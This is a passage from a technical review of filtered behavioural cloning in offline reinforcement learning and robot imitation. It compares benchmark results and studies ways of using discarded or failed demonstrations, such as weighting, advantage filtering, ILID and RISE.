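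| Data | Plain cloning | CQL | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, medium | 53.9 | 43.9 | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| D4RL, medium-replay | 14.6 | 49.0 | 58.8 | 69.4 |
| D4RL, medium-expert | 47.7 | 29.4 | 104.3 | 104.6 |
| D4RL, all nine sets | 38.7 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Robomimic, success rate | 45% | 30% | 86% | 89% |

Filtered cloning's lead over Decision Transformer is small. It scored higher on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, but if the two methods were equally good, filtered cloning would still win on at least seven about 9% of the time by chance. Its main advantage is that its network has about half as many parameters and trains in about a third of the time. When Omori and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data alone, its D4RL average fell from 75.4 to 72.9. This may mean that it had been learning something from the poor episodes,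 though the scores varied a lot between runs.

Filtered cloning's large lead over CQL depends on moving the reward to the last step. This doesn't affect filtered cloning, which uses only the total, but CQL then has to assign credit among up to 1,000 earlier steps. With the original rewards, CQL averaged 83.6 on the same nine datasets in the tests by Bhargava and colleagues, compared with 78.2 for filtered cloning. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, tuned CQL heavily and also found it ahead with the original rewards, by 78.3 to 69.3.

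Sparse rewards don't always make CQL perform badly either. Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested CQL and Decision Transformer on a simulated four-legged body, with a reward of 1 for the top 25% of episodes and 0 for the others. CQL beat Decision Transformer on two of four datasets, lost clearly on one and roughly tied on the other. The episodes with a reward of 1 are exactly those that a 25% filter would keep, but the comparison did not include filtered cloning.

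On Robomimic, filtered cloning succeeded 94% of the time at lifting the cube and 84% of the time on the Can task, compared with 46% and 45% for plain cloning. These figures come from the saved version, or checkpoint, of each policy that did best in tests during training. Picking the highest of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is. With 50 test episodes, chance moves a success rate of 84% by about five points, so selection can't explain gaps of around 40 points, but it could easily explain the three points between filtered cloning and Decision Transformer. An engineer with a real robot would also have to run the checkpoints to find the best one. Chen and colleagues raised the same objection to choosing the best percentage.

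Plain cloning did surprisingly well here too. Only 16% of the demonstrators' cube episodes and 18% of their Can episodes succeeded, so an exact copy would do no better. The clones may have improved on this by averaging out random variation in the agent's actions, and the choice of checkpoint would also have helped.

No independent replication of the comparison appears to have come out by October 2026. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) compares a newer variant with 18 earlier methods on D4RL, including plain cloning but not filtered cloning.

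### How much filtering adds to plain cloning

Older studies provide a partial check, because two of them ran both plain cloning and top-10% cloning on the same nine D4RL datasets. Each cell gives the average score for plain cloning, then for filtered cloning:

| Study | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omori and colleagues | 53.9 → 60.8 | 14.6 → 69.4 | 47.7 → 104.6 | 38.7 → 78.2 |
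| Tarasov and colleagues | 53.0 → 55.1 | 29.1 → 49.5 | 69.1 → 103.3 | 50.4 → 69.3 |
| *RvS* | 56.9 → 58.1 | 26.9 → 59.7 | 71.7 → 104.3 | 51.8 → 74.0 |

In all three studies, filtering helps a great deal when the recordings mix good and bad behaviour. But the average gain is 39 points in the first study and only 19 and 22 in the others, mostly because plain cloning scored lower in the first. Omori and colleagues' figures for plain cloning on D4RL match those of Bhargava and colleagues to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from the same runs. *RvS* reports that both kinds of cloning were tuned thoroughly. A gain of about 20 points is therefore a safer estimate for these datasets than 39.

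The medium sets, with one demonstrator each, are the hardest test for a filter. On Hopper, Omori and colleagues' filtered clone scored 61.1 and their plain clone 64.4, a difference well within the variation between runs. On Walker, their score rose from 54.6 to 77.7 with filtering, probably because their plain clone was unusually poor. In the other three studies that ran both methods on the Walker set, plain cloning scored between 63 and 77, and filtering changed the result by at most about four points.

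### Losses on human demonstrations

D4RL also includes a few sets of human demonstrations in simulators, and filtering lowered the scores on some of them. In one small set, people control a simulated robot in a kitchen, and the score depends on how many subtasks the robot completes. In *RvS*, plain cloning scored 65.0 on this set and cloning the top 10% scored 4.0. Tarasov and colleagues found that the same filter reduced the score from 71.0 to 27.0 on human recordings of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. Both methods scored close to zero on three other human datasets in their tests.

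These losses have at least two possible causes. The filter left very few demonstrations to learn from, and it may also have removed states that the clone needed in its training data. Cloning a random tenth of the same demonstrations would help separate these causes, since that sample would be just as small but not biased towards good outcomes. *FaST* (2026) controls for size differently, using artificial data. A model generates five times as many individual steps as the experiment needs, and the filter keeps the best fifth, so the filtered and unfiltered sets are the same size. The paper notes that filtering still reduces coverage because it discards states along with actions.

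The success-only filter did better on AntMaze, a D4RL task in which a four-legged body has to reach a goal in a maze. In *RvS*, it raised the average score from 16.7 to 41.4. On the two datasets for the largest maze, plain cloning never reached the goal, while the filtered clones scored 28.0 and 34.3. Tarasov and colleagues used a top-10% rule on the same kind of data and averaged 19.7, against 17.2 for plain cloning. A top-10% rule keeps some failures when fewer than 10% of the episodes in a dataset succeed, which may explain some of the difference.

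### What the benchmark scores leave out

Bhargava and colleagues describe all their tasks as deterministic. The exact analysis showed that in deterministic tasks, the states in the kept episodes can differ from those π+ visits only because of where the episodes start. The simulated bodies begin every episode in nearly the same posture, so M should be close to 1 for them. In Robomimic, the objects start in random positions, and a success filter may remove most of the episodes with awkward ones, but average success rates don't show whether it did. None of these tasks involves the kind of bad luck the courier meets on the mountain pass. Only tests in random environments, such as the games by Paster and colleagues, address that problem.

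Bhargava and colleagues did add noise to the policies' actions. With moderate noise, Decision Transformer, CQL and plain cloning all lost about the same share of their scores when trained on medium-expert data. With stronger noise and medium-replay data, CQL held up best. The experiment did not include filtered cloning, so it doesn't show how well that method copes with being pushed off course. Including it would still not have tested the selection of lucky episodes, because the noise was added only during testing, not when the data was recorded.

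Trained agents also produced most of the benchmark data. The medium-replay sets include behaviour from an agent that had barely begun to learn, which is easy to filter out. Human demonstrators usually know roughly how to do the task and differ in subtler ways. Bhargava and colleagues found that plain cloning beat Decision Transformer on average on human Robomimic data but did much worse than it on machine-generated data. The ranking of methods on one kind of data therefore doesn't reliably predict their ranking on the other.

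The benchmarks report returns and success rates, which don't show whether the mismatch caused a failure. A filtered clone that fails at the Can task 16% of the time might be meeting object positions that the filter made rare, making small errors that lead it into unfamiliar states, or choosing badly in states that its data cover well. Held-out loss can't distinguish these causes either. In *RvS*, the link between held-out loss and performance on the kitchen tasks varied too much between datasets for the loss to be a reliable guide for choosing settings.

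### Measuring the states the clone reaches

A simulator makes it fairly easy to measure the mismatch directly. The following design is a proposal, not a description of an existing experiment. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so counting visits won't work. Instead, a researcher can save the states that a filtered clone passes through, add an equal number of states from the kept demonstrations, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is accurate and gives a state probability p of coming from the clone, then such states are

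p / (1 − p)

times as common among the clone's states as in its training data. Stuck vans were 8.2 times as common in the courier's new trips as in the kept ones, so their p would be about 0.89. The largest ratio is hard to estimate from a finite sample. The share of the clone's steps spent in states with a ratio above, say, five would be more stable and would say more about performance.

This ratio reflects both the effect of the filter and the clone's own errors, so the experiment needs a control. The researcher can train another clone on a random set of episodes, the same size as the kept set, and compare the states it reaches with the states in its own training data. This shows how far a clone drifts when it has little data but no filter. If the filtered clone drifts much further, selection by outcome is the likely reason.

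The researcher should also check what the clone does in the over-represented states. This is easier with machine-generated data, if someone has saved the agent that produced them. The researcher can put the simulator into a state the clone reached, run the agent from there many times, and keep the runs that succeed. The first actions of those runs are samples from π+ in that state, so the researcher can compare the clone's loss on them with its ordinary held-out loss. If the agent never succeeds from the state, filtering could not have taught the clone a way out. Human demonstrators can't repeat a situation thousands of times, so the same check on human data would have far fewer samples.

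## Human demonstrations on robots: what success-only data leave out

People who steer a robot arm by remote control sometimes miss a grasp, notice the mistake and try again. Such episodes show a clone how to recover, but whether a filter keeps them depends on what it measures.

A success filter keeps an episode with a missed grasp only if the operator still completes the task. Suppose an operator misses the first grasp in 20% of episodes and completes the task in 90% of those, while all the other episodes succeed. Missed grasps then appear in 18% of the kept episodes, almost as many as before. The filter removed far more of the stuck vans in the courier example, because only one in ten arrived on time. A success filter mostly removes the mistakes that people seldom fix, such as knocking an object out of reach.

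Filtering on speed removes far more of the episodes with a missed grasp, because a second attempt takes time. Suppose an episode without a missed grasp lasts 10 to 20 seconds, with all durations equally likely, and a missed grasp adds 5 seconds. Keeping the fastest half of the successful episodes reduces the share with a missed grasp from 18% to about 3%, and keeping the fastest tenth reduces it to zero. An engineer can filter on speed by accident by keeping the episodes with the highest returns. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, and later rewards count for less, those episodes are the fastest ones.

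### Demonstrators of different skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Robomimic collection and compared demonstrators of different skill. Six people steered a simulated arm remotely, and each gave 50 demonstrations of every task. The researchers labelled the two experienced people "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse". They trained one kind of clone that uses only the current state and another that also uses earlier steps. The table gives success rates on the Can task and on Square, in which the arm fits a square nut over a rod.

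| Demonstrators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and okay | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and worse | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Each figure averages three training runs and uses the checkpoint from each run that scored best in 50 test episodes.

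Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered the success rate of the clone without memory on both tasks. On Square, it raised the success rate of the clone with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Discarding the worse operators' demonstrations can therefore help a network without memory and hurt one with memory. A likely reason is that the last few steps show which operator's style a demonstration follows, so a network with memory can continue in that style instead of mixing several.

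The difficulty of the task also affects how much data an engineer can discard without a large drop in performance. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a random 20% of the human demonstrations was enough for success rates of at least 75% on the two easiest tasks. On harder tasks, including Square, performance fell substantially even when half the data was kept.

Another of their datasets comes close to isolating the effect of an outcome filter. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, a success and a failure in which they deliberately threw the can out of the bin. A success filter would keep one demonstration per starting position, so it would not favour easy starts. Trained on all 200 demonstrations, the clone without memory succeeded 64% of the time and the clone with memory 70%. The paper's main results do not include a clone trained on the 100 successes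 alone, and deliberate throws are a poor substitute for accidental mistakes.

### Consistent actions and varied states

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) examines two properties of demonstrations that affect how well a clone performs: *action consistency*, the degree to which demonstrators take the same action in the same state, and *state diversity*, the range of states the demonstrations cover.

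Their main bound shows why both matter. For an episode of H steps, with t counted from zero,

KL(clone's states, demonstrator's states) ≤ (1/H) × Σ (H − t) × E[ KL(clone's actions, demonstrator's actions) ]

The left side measures how far the clone's states drift from the demonstrator's. E, on the right, is an average over the states the clone visits at step t. Early disagreements count most because they can affect more of the episode. Consistent actions are easier to learn from a few examples, which keeps the disagreements small. But training reduces disagreement only in states that are in the data or similar to those that are, so the data also need to cover the states the clone will visit.

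Filtered cloning copies π+, so π+ replaces the demonstrator in this formula. The bound then limits how far the clone drifts from the states π+ visits, which may already differ from the states in the kept demonstrations.

Filtering can make actions more consistent while making the data less diverse. In the courier example, it made the drivers' response to getting stuck perfectly consistent, but reduced the share of trips with a stuck van from 10% to 1.4%. But filtering doesn't always make actions more consistent. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, people took the better action only 10% of the time, and keeping only the successes produced an even split between the two actions.

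State diversity helps most when the demonstrator responds well to unusual states. Belkhale and colleagues tested this with scripted controllers on Square and on a simpler task in which a point moves around an obstacle. In some recordings they added noise to the movement, so the recorded action was still the script's response to wherever the arm or point had ended up. In others they added noise to the script's actions, so the recorded actions included that noise.

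Noise in the movement generally improved the clones until the data became too thinly spread. Noise in the actions did much more harm when there were few demonstrations, even when it produced a similar variety of states. In the useful recordings, something pushed the controller off course and it steered back. A speed filter is likely to discard human episodes like these.

These properties are harder to measure in human data. On Square, the better operators' demonstrations averaged 190 steps and the worse operators' 350, so filtering the pooled data by speed would mostly select the better operators' demonstrations. But the worse operators' actions had slightly lower measured variation, even though policies cloned from their data succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the better operators. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure, which compares single steps, missed differences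 in strategy, such as grasping different parts of the nut. State diversity did not track success either. The two properties help explain why a clone fails, but filtering by these measurements would be unreliable.

### Starting a robot in a failure state

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recovery directly on real robots in four tabletop tasks, such as inserting a brush into a tube. For each task, they recorded 50 ordinary successes by remote control. They also recorded 50 recoveries, each starting from a failure set up on purpose, such as a brush held beside the tube after a failed insertion. People wearing cameras gave further demonstrations with their own hands.

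The researchers then tested each policy from 20 ordinary starts and 20 failure starts per task, or 80 of each in total. The robot had five minutes per run and could retry, but it could not reset the task.

| Training data for each task | Ordinary starts | Failure starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 30 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 50 robot successes, 300 hand successes | 36 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 45 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
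| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries, 300 hand recoveries | 57 of 80 | 57 of 80 |

For failure starts, adding the 50 robot recoveries raised the success rate from 0% to 52.5%. The 95% confidence intervals are 0 to 4.6% before and 41.7 to 63.1% after, so chance in the test runs can't explain the difference. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because Ge and colleagues trained each model only once.

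A small number of recoveries helped a lot. The robot succeeded from 28 of the 80 failure starts with 20 robot recoveries per task, from 42 with 50, and from 48 with 80. An operator could record 62 ordinary successes an hour or about 49 recoveries, so collecting 50 recoveries took about an hour per task.

Hand recordings took about a tenth as long to collect, but training with 300 hand recoveries and no robot recoveries produced only 7 successes from failure starts. Hand recoveries helped much more when the policy could also learn from robot recoveries how to make the corrections with a gripper. The paper's method learns how much correction a situation needs from the hand recordings and learns the movements from the robot data. It succeeded from 68 of the 80 failure starts and 64 of the 80 ordinary ones.

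The recoveries also doubled the amount of robot data, and Ge and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on 100 ordinary robot successes. Extra data alone might therefore explain some or all of the improvement from ordinary starts. It is less likely to explain the improvement from failure starts, since adding 300 hand successes left that result at zero. The test failures were of the same kinds as those in the recovery demonstrations, though not identical.

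In this experiment, the researchers recorded ordinary successes and recoveries separately instead of filtering natural human episodes by outcome. A success filter would have kept any episodes in which the operator made a mistake and then fixed it. The result of 0 out of 80 therefore shows what can happen when the data contain no recoveries, as might be the case after a strict speed filter.

### Why better recovery may not raise ordinary success

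A larger test in simulation appears to give a less encouraging result. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several large robot models on LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated robot tasks, and saved 2,178 states in which a model had failed but could still complete the task.

Some of these failures needed only another attempt at a grasp, while others required the robot to pick up a fallen object or clear something out of the way. On one group of tasks, the model GR00T N1.5 recovered from 51.9% of the easiest failures and none of the hardest. Another policy missed a bowl and carried its empty gripper to the plate, much like the earlier example of the missed cup.

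Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failures, which the researchers excluded from the final test. Adding these recordings to the training data raised GR00T N1.5's average recovery rate from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its ordinary success rate rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. For a second model, OpenVLA-OFT, the recovery rate rose to 25.4%, while ordinary success fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. (The paper's text gives this model's original recovery rate as 20.8%, but the four results in its table average 23.0%.)

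Liu and colleagues conclude that recovery training transfers poorly to failures during ordinary runs. A short calculation, original here, suggests a different explanation. Let f be the probability that an ordinary run gets into a failure state, and r the probability of recovering from it. If every other run succeeds, the ordinary success rate is

S = 1 − f × (1 − r)

Raising r without changing f therefore increases S by f times the increase in r. We can estimate f from each model's original results, assuming that the test failures resemble those in ordinary runs:

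| Policy | Estimated f | Increase in recovery | Predicted increase in S | Observed increase in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' robot | 62.5% | 52.5 points | 32.8 points | 18.8 points |
| GR00T N1.5 | 16.4% | 3.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 2.4 points | 0.1 points | −0.5 points |

For GR00T N1.5, the observed increase is almost exactly what the formula predicts if the new skill transfers completely. Recovery improved only slightly and the model seldom needed it, so ordinary success could not have increased much. Liu and colleagues describe ten trials per ordinary task. With that few trials, chance could shift the difference between two averages by about two points, so neither model's ordinary result shows whether the skill transferred completely or not at all.

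The robot in the experiment by Ge and colleagues failed often and learned to recover about half the time, so its ordinary success rate could rise much more. The rate still rose less than predicted. The shortfall may be due to chance, or some ordinary runs may have ended in failures the robot could not undo, such as knocking over the tube.

The two experiments also trained their policies on different amounts of relevant recovery data. Ge and colleagues recorded 50 recoveries for each task, all from closely related failures. Liu and colleagues collected about 29 recoveries per task across 110 tasks, and the failures within a task could be quite different.

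Other features of the design make the effect of the recovery data in *LIBERO-Recover* uncertain. The researchers changed the training settings along with the data, for example by freezing the part of the network that processes images. They did not retrain the models on the original data with the new settings, so the settings may account for some of the change in both success rates. Half of the recovery tests also began with the gripper fully closed, which is rare at the start of ordinary runs, so success at these tests may not reflect how well a model deals with its own failures.

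Recovery also depended on how often a policy received new observations. Liu and colleagues found that recovery rates fell as they increased the number of actions carried out per observation from 4 to 32. But carrying out several actions per observation reduced drift in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, so the best number may depend on whether a policy needs to avoid small errors or respond to large ones.

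### Choosing demonstrations by the policy they produce

A demonstration can succeed and still teach a robot something unhelpful. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* gives the example of a person picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. The person may do this reliably, but the spoon tends to slip from the robot's gripper. The outcome label records what happened when the person controlled the robot, but the engineer needs to know what will happen when the cloned policy controls it.

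Some researchers therefore choose demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy. *CUPID* (2025) looks for the demonstrations that maximize the policy's performance when it acts. It runs a trained policy, then uses *influence functions* to work out which demonstrations helped. These functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. In its experiments, choosing demonstrations by common measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random.

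*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions, to select from data that mix successful trajectories with others. A policy trained on its selection grasped a banana with a real robot 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method. *TUCO* (2026), which selects simulated demonstrations to help train real robots, warns against scoring each demonstration separately, because the highest-scoring ones may all be similar and miss a situation that a lower-scoring one covers. A demonstration that includes a recovery could easily score lower and still cover a situation the others miss.

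These methods change much more than the outcome filter. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) comes closer to testing the filter alone, but with scripted demonstrations. In 16 of them, a simulated arm carried a bowl to a plate, and in the other 64 it dropped the bowl on the way. A policy cloned from all 80 demonstrations succeeded 3.3% of the time, while one cloned from only the 16 successes succeeded 93.3%.

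This case is unusually easy for filtering because all the failures had the same cause and none of the successes depended on the arm recovering from a drop. The size of the difference may also be a poor guide to other data. Bedi tried several automatic scores that each kept 60 demonstrations, at least 44 of which must have been failures. One of these selections still produced a clone that succeeded 90% of the time, so a small change in the mix reversed the clone's behaviour. The score that best identified the failures led to a success rate of only 13.3%, which supports judging a selection by the policy it produces.

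As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only the outcome filter on human demonstrations. The D4RL comparisons on human data also made the datasets much smaller. A cleaner experiment could train clones on three sets of equal size, drawn from the same human recordings: a random sample of all episodes, a random sample of the successes, and the fastest successes. Researchers could then test each clone from ordinary starts and from states just after a demonstrator's mistake. If both clones trained on successes did well from ordinary starts, but only the one trained on randomly chosen successes did well after mistakes, the likely cause would be that the speed filter had removed recoveries.

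## Offline remedies: using the discarded demonstrations

Discarded recordings still contain useful information. A late delivery may begin with a sensible choice of road, and a failed grasp shows how an object moves when the gripper knocks it. An engineer can train on these recordings, or change how the clone generalizes from the ones that passed, without collecting more demonstrations.

### Weighting episodes instead of deleting them

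The mildest change is to keep every episode but train more often on the good ones. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort episodes into 20 bins by return. For each training example they first draw a bin, then pick an episode from it at random. The probability of drawing bin b is proportional to

f_b / (f_b + λ) × exp( −(r* − r_b) / κ )

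Here f_b is the share of all episodes that fall in the bin, r_b is their average return, and r* is the highest return in the data. The exponential gives more weight to bins with high returns. Nguyen and colleagues set κ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile, so the exponential is 0.37 for a bin at the 90th percentile and 0.05 for a bin three times as far below the best. The first factor, with λ at 0.01, stops nearly empty bins from dominating.

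They explain the benefit of weighting as a trade-off between bias and variance. Giving every episode equal weight biases the policy towards poor behaviour. Keeping only the top 10% removes most of that bias, but the result then depends on a few episodes and varies more. Weighting is meant to strike a balance between the two.

Their test used the return-conditioned policies from *RvS*, not plain clones. They also tried a second change, a penalty that keeps the policy close to recorded actions when the engineer requests a higher return than any in the data. These are average scores on the six Walker and Hopper datasets from D4RL:

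| | All episodes equally | Top 10% only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 80.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| With the penalty | 81.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 |

Weighting beat the hard filter in both rows, but without the penalty it did no better than using the unmodified data. When both methods used the penalty, the filter did better on two of the Hopper datasets. On the six AntMaze datasets, weighting raised the average success rate from about 18% to 29%, below the 41.4% that *RvS* reports for cloning only the successes. The evidence for weighting over filtering is therefore modest, and a plain clone might respond differently because it can't use the return to tell good episodes from bad.

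Giving failed demonstrations less weight, instead of discarding them, restores some of the lost coverage. Suppose each late courier trip counts a tenth as much as an on-time one. Stuck vans then make up 2.6% of the weighted data, compared with 1.4% under the success filter. But most of the restored examples show a driver waiting for help. With unlimited data, the clone would cut through the fence 53% of the time when stuck, and it would arrive on time on 77.3% of trips instead of 83.1%. Weighting also treats a high return as a sign of good behaviour, so it still favours demonstrations that had good luck or an easy start.

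### Judging single actions

A weight on a whole episode treats a good first move and the blunder that followed it alike. *Advantage filtering* judges each step separately. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

or how much better the action does than the average action in that state. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, describe two versions. One clones only the steps with a positive advantage, and the other gives each step a weight of exp(βA), where β controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. Good moves in failed episodes survive in both.

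For the courier, measured against the human drivers, the pass has an advantage of 0.11 and the valley road −0.11. When the van is stuck, cutting the fence has an advantage of 0.9 and waiting −0.1. The table compares the methods with unlimited data and exact advantages:

| Training method | Cuts the fence, if stuck | On time | Trips with a cut fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone all trips | 10% | 71% | 1% |
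| Count late trips a tenth | 53% | 77.3% | 6% |
| Clone on-time trips | 100% | 83.1% | 11.5% |
| Clone actions with positive advantage | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The last method always takes the pass and always gets out when stuck, but it also cuts the fence 20 times as often as the humans did. Unlike the success filter, a yes-or-no advantage filter doesn't limit how much an action's probability can rise, because an action only slightly better than average can replace all the others.

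Advantage filtering corrects for luck if the estimates of Q average over many outcomes, much as ESPER averages over similar episodes. A driver's decision to take the pass then gets the same score whether or not the van got stuck afterwards. But the method does not create missing examples, and a set of 100 trips may still contain none in which a driver cuts the fence.

The engineer also has to estimate Q, usually by training a second network, called a *critic*, on all the data. Grigsby and Qi tested this on five simulated control tasks, with recordings of varying quality. Their noisiest mixed dataset held 100,000 steps from expert policies and 6.5 million from poor ones. They identified several difficulties:

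- The critics typically gave more than half of the steps a negative advantage, and sometimes as many as 90%. Each batch then contained few usable examples, which made training less stable.
- Many estimates were so close to zero that noise decided whether the filter kept the step.
- The exponential version was very sensitive to its settings. On one Hopper dataset, raising β from 3 to 10 cut the score from 3,622 to 26.

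They used the yes-or-no version for their main experiments and sampled steps with a high estimated advantage more often during policy training. They report state-of-the-art policies on benchmark tasks even where poor steps outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1.

### Learning values from every episode

Full offline reinforcement learning goes further, using the estimated values to choose actions instead of only selecting which ones to clone. It can join the good start of one failed episode to the good ending of another, which researchers call *stitching*. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare it with cloning for tasks whose total return is at most 1. Their bounds use a quantity C\*, a relative of the mismatch factor M. It is the largest ratio, over pairs of a state and an action, of how often the best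 policy visits the pair to how often the recordings contain it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the return lost relative to the best policy is at most

cloning: (C\* − 1) × H + |S| × H / N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C\* × |S| × H / N) + C\* × |S| × H / N

where |S| is the number of states, H the effective horizon and N the number of recorded steps. The first term for cloning doesn't shrink with more data, because a clone of mediocre behaviour stays mediocre. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning do shrink, provided the recordings contain everything the best policy does at least occasionally. Filtering lowers N, but may lower C\* too by removing bad episodes. If C\* is exactly 1, as when the best policy made all the recordings, Kumar and colleagues show that no method can do much better than cloning without further assumptions.

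They also argue that the advantage depends on how many *critical states* a task has, meaning states where only a few actions are nearly as good as the best one. A robot can approach a cup from many directions, but must close its gripper in the right place. Rewards help a learner quickly find the many acceptable actions in non-critical states, whereas a clone is trained to reproduce whichever ones the demonstrator took. This suggests that filtering does the most harm when it removes examples from critical states. Losing examples of an open road does little harm, but being stuck on the pass is a critical state, because one recorded action always succeeds there and the other always fails.

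Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on three simulated grasping tasks. Policies cloned from a scripted expert's demonstrations succeeded 14.5% to 33.2% of the time, depending on the task. CQL succeeded 23.5% to 51.9% of the time with the same data, and 85.7% to 92.4% with an equal amount of data from a noisier expert, including failed attempts. The noisy data presumably showed what happens away from the expert's usual path. These comparisons don't include a policy cloned from only the noisy expert's successes, so they can't separate the value of the failures from that of the wider range of successes.

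Results on human demonstrations were less encouraging. On four tasks with a simulated hand, CQL scored somewhat higher than cloning on one, lower on another, and about the same on the other two. Those scores came after tuning, and without it CQL did worse than cloning on all three human-demonstration tasks where either method ever succeeded. Later experiments confirm that the choice of algorithm matters. In 2025, Omori and colleagues found that CQL scored well below filtered cloning on machine-generated Robomimic data.

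In principle, learned values can address the problem of luck. They can also address hard starts and lost coverage where some recording shows how to succeed from those states. A critic can still assign wrong values to actions that are rare in the data, an error CQL is meant to guard against.

### Selecting actions that lead back to familiar states

Some methods use failed recordings without knowing how much reward each one earned. ILID, the method in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024), selects actions by the states they lead to. It starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of imperfect ones. A classifier finds states in the imperfect set that resemble expert states, and ILID selects the last few actions before each of them. It clones these actions only in states that the expert demonstrations don't cover,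 and copies the expert everywhere else.

If a failed recording shows a van drifting off the road, returning to it, and later breaking down, a success filter would discard the whole trip. ILID can keep the return to the road, so it addresses both hard starts and lost coverage. Yue and colleagues prove a bound for a simple case, in which an action always has the same result and one action leads from an unfamiliar start to a familiar one. With enough examples of such actions, the bound on the loss in total reward does not grow with episode length, provided the expert does about equally well from every start.

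ILID beat all six competing methods on 20 of 21 simulated tasks, using between 1 and 25 expert demonstrations and 1,000 imperfect ones for each task. With camera images as input, it succeeded on 37.8% of attempts at Robomimic's Square task, compared with 2.0% for a policy cloned from the expert demonstrations.

ILID relies on the assumption that actions have fixed results. When they don't, luck can bias its selection much as it biases a success filter. Suppose one way of freeing a jammed object works one time in ten and otherwise breaks the object. ILID would select the action from the recordings where it worked and ignore the ones where it didn't.

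### Rewarding a return to the demonstrations

*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise et al., 2025) introduces RISE, which replaces ILID's selection rule with learned values. Each step earns a reward of 1 if it comes from an expert demonstration and 0 otherwise. Later rewards count for less, so the values favour short routes back to states where the expert demonstrations apply. For example, with a discount of 0.99 per step, reaching such a state in ten steps is worth about 90% as much as being there already, and reaching it in 100 steps is worth about 37% as much.

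RISE trains one network to estimate these values and a second to propose actions like those in the recordings, expert or not. The robot takes the proposal with the highest value. Huang and colleagues found that this often failed at first because the proposals were too narrow. Two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the second network proposed only what somebody had done in nearly the same situation, even when the value network rated a slightly different action higher. They widened the proposals by adding a training penalty that makes them change more smoothly from one state to the next, and by adding training examples that pair each state with actions from similar-looking states.

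The expert demonstrations covered a narrow range of starting positions, and the tests used a wider one. In some tasks, the extra recordings were *play data*, in which a person moves the objects around without completing the task. In others they were poor or failed attempts, the kind of data an outcome filter discards. The first two rows average the success rates over several simulated tasks, and the others are single tasks on a real robot:

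| Tasks and extra data | Clone of expert data | Clone of all data | ILID | Values, narrow proposals | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated, play | 13.7% | 0.4% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 48.7% |
| Three simulated, poor attempts | 19.8% | 30.0% | 26.5% | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| Lampshade, play | 17.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Cloth folding, play | 0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Furniture leg, poor attempts | 25.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

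RISE did best on all 11 tasks, though on one of them it beat the version with narrow proposals by only 0.3 points. Its largest lead over ILID in simulation came on an assembly task, where it succeeded 51.3% of the time and ILID 9.3%. The robot had to tip a part upright and then bring it back to a familiar position. ILID needs a recording that reaches an expert state within a few steps, while learned values can connect two recordings that each show half the way back. CQL, which also learned from all the data, never succeeded on the real robot.

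The rows with poor attempts are the most relevant to filtering. In all three simulated tasks, cloning everything beat cloning only the expert demonstrations, so discarding the poor attempts hurt performance more than copying them did. With the furniture leg, cloning only the expert demonstrations did better. RISE beat both methods on every task.

Huang and colleagues also had RISE learn from its own attempts, adding its successes to the expert set and its failures to the other set. After two rounds, its success rate rose from 20% to 60% on the lampshade task and from 26.3% to 49.0% on a simulated assembly task. These rounds require robot time but no further human demonstrations.

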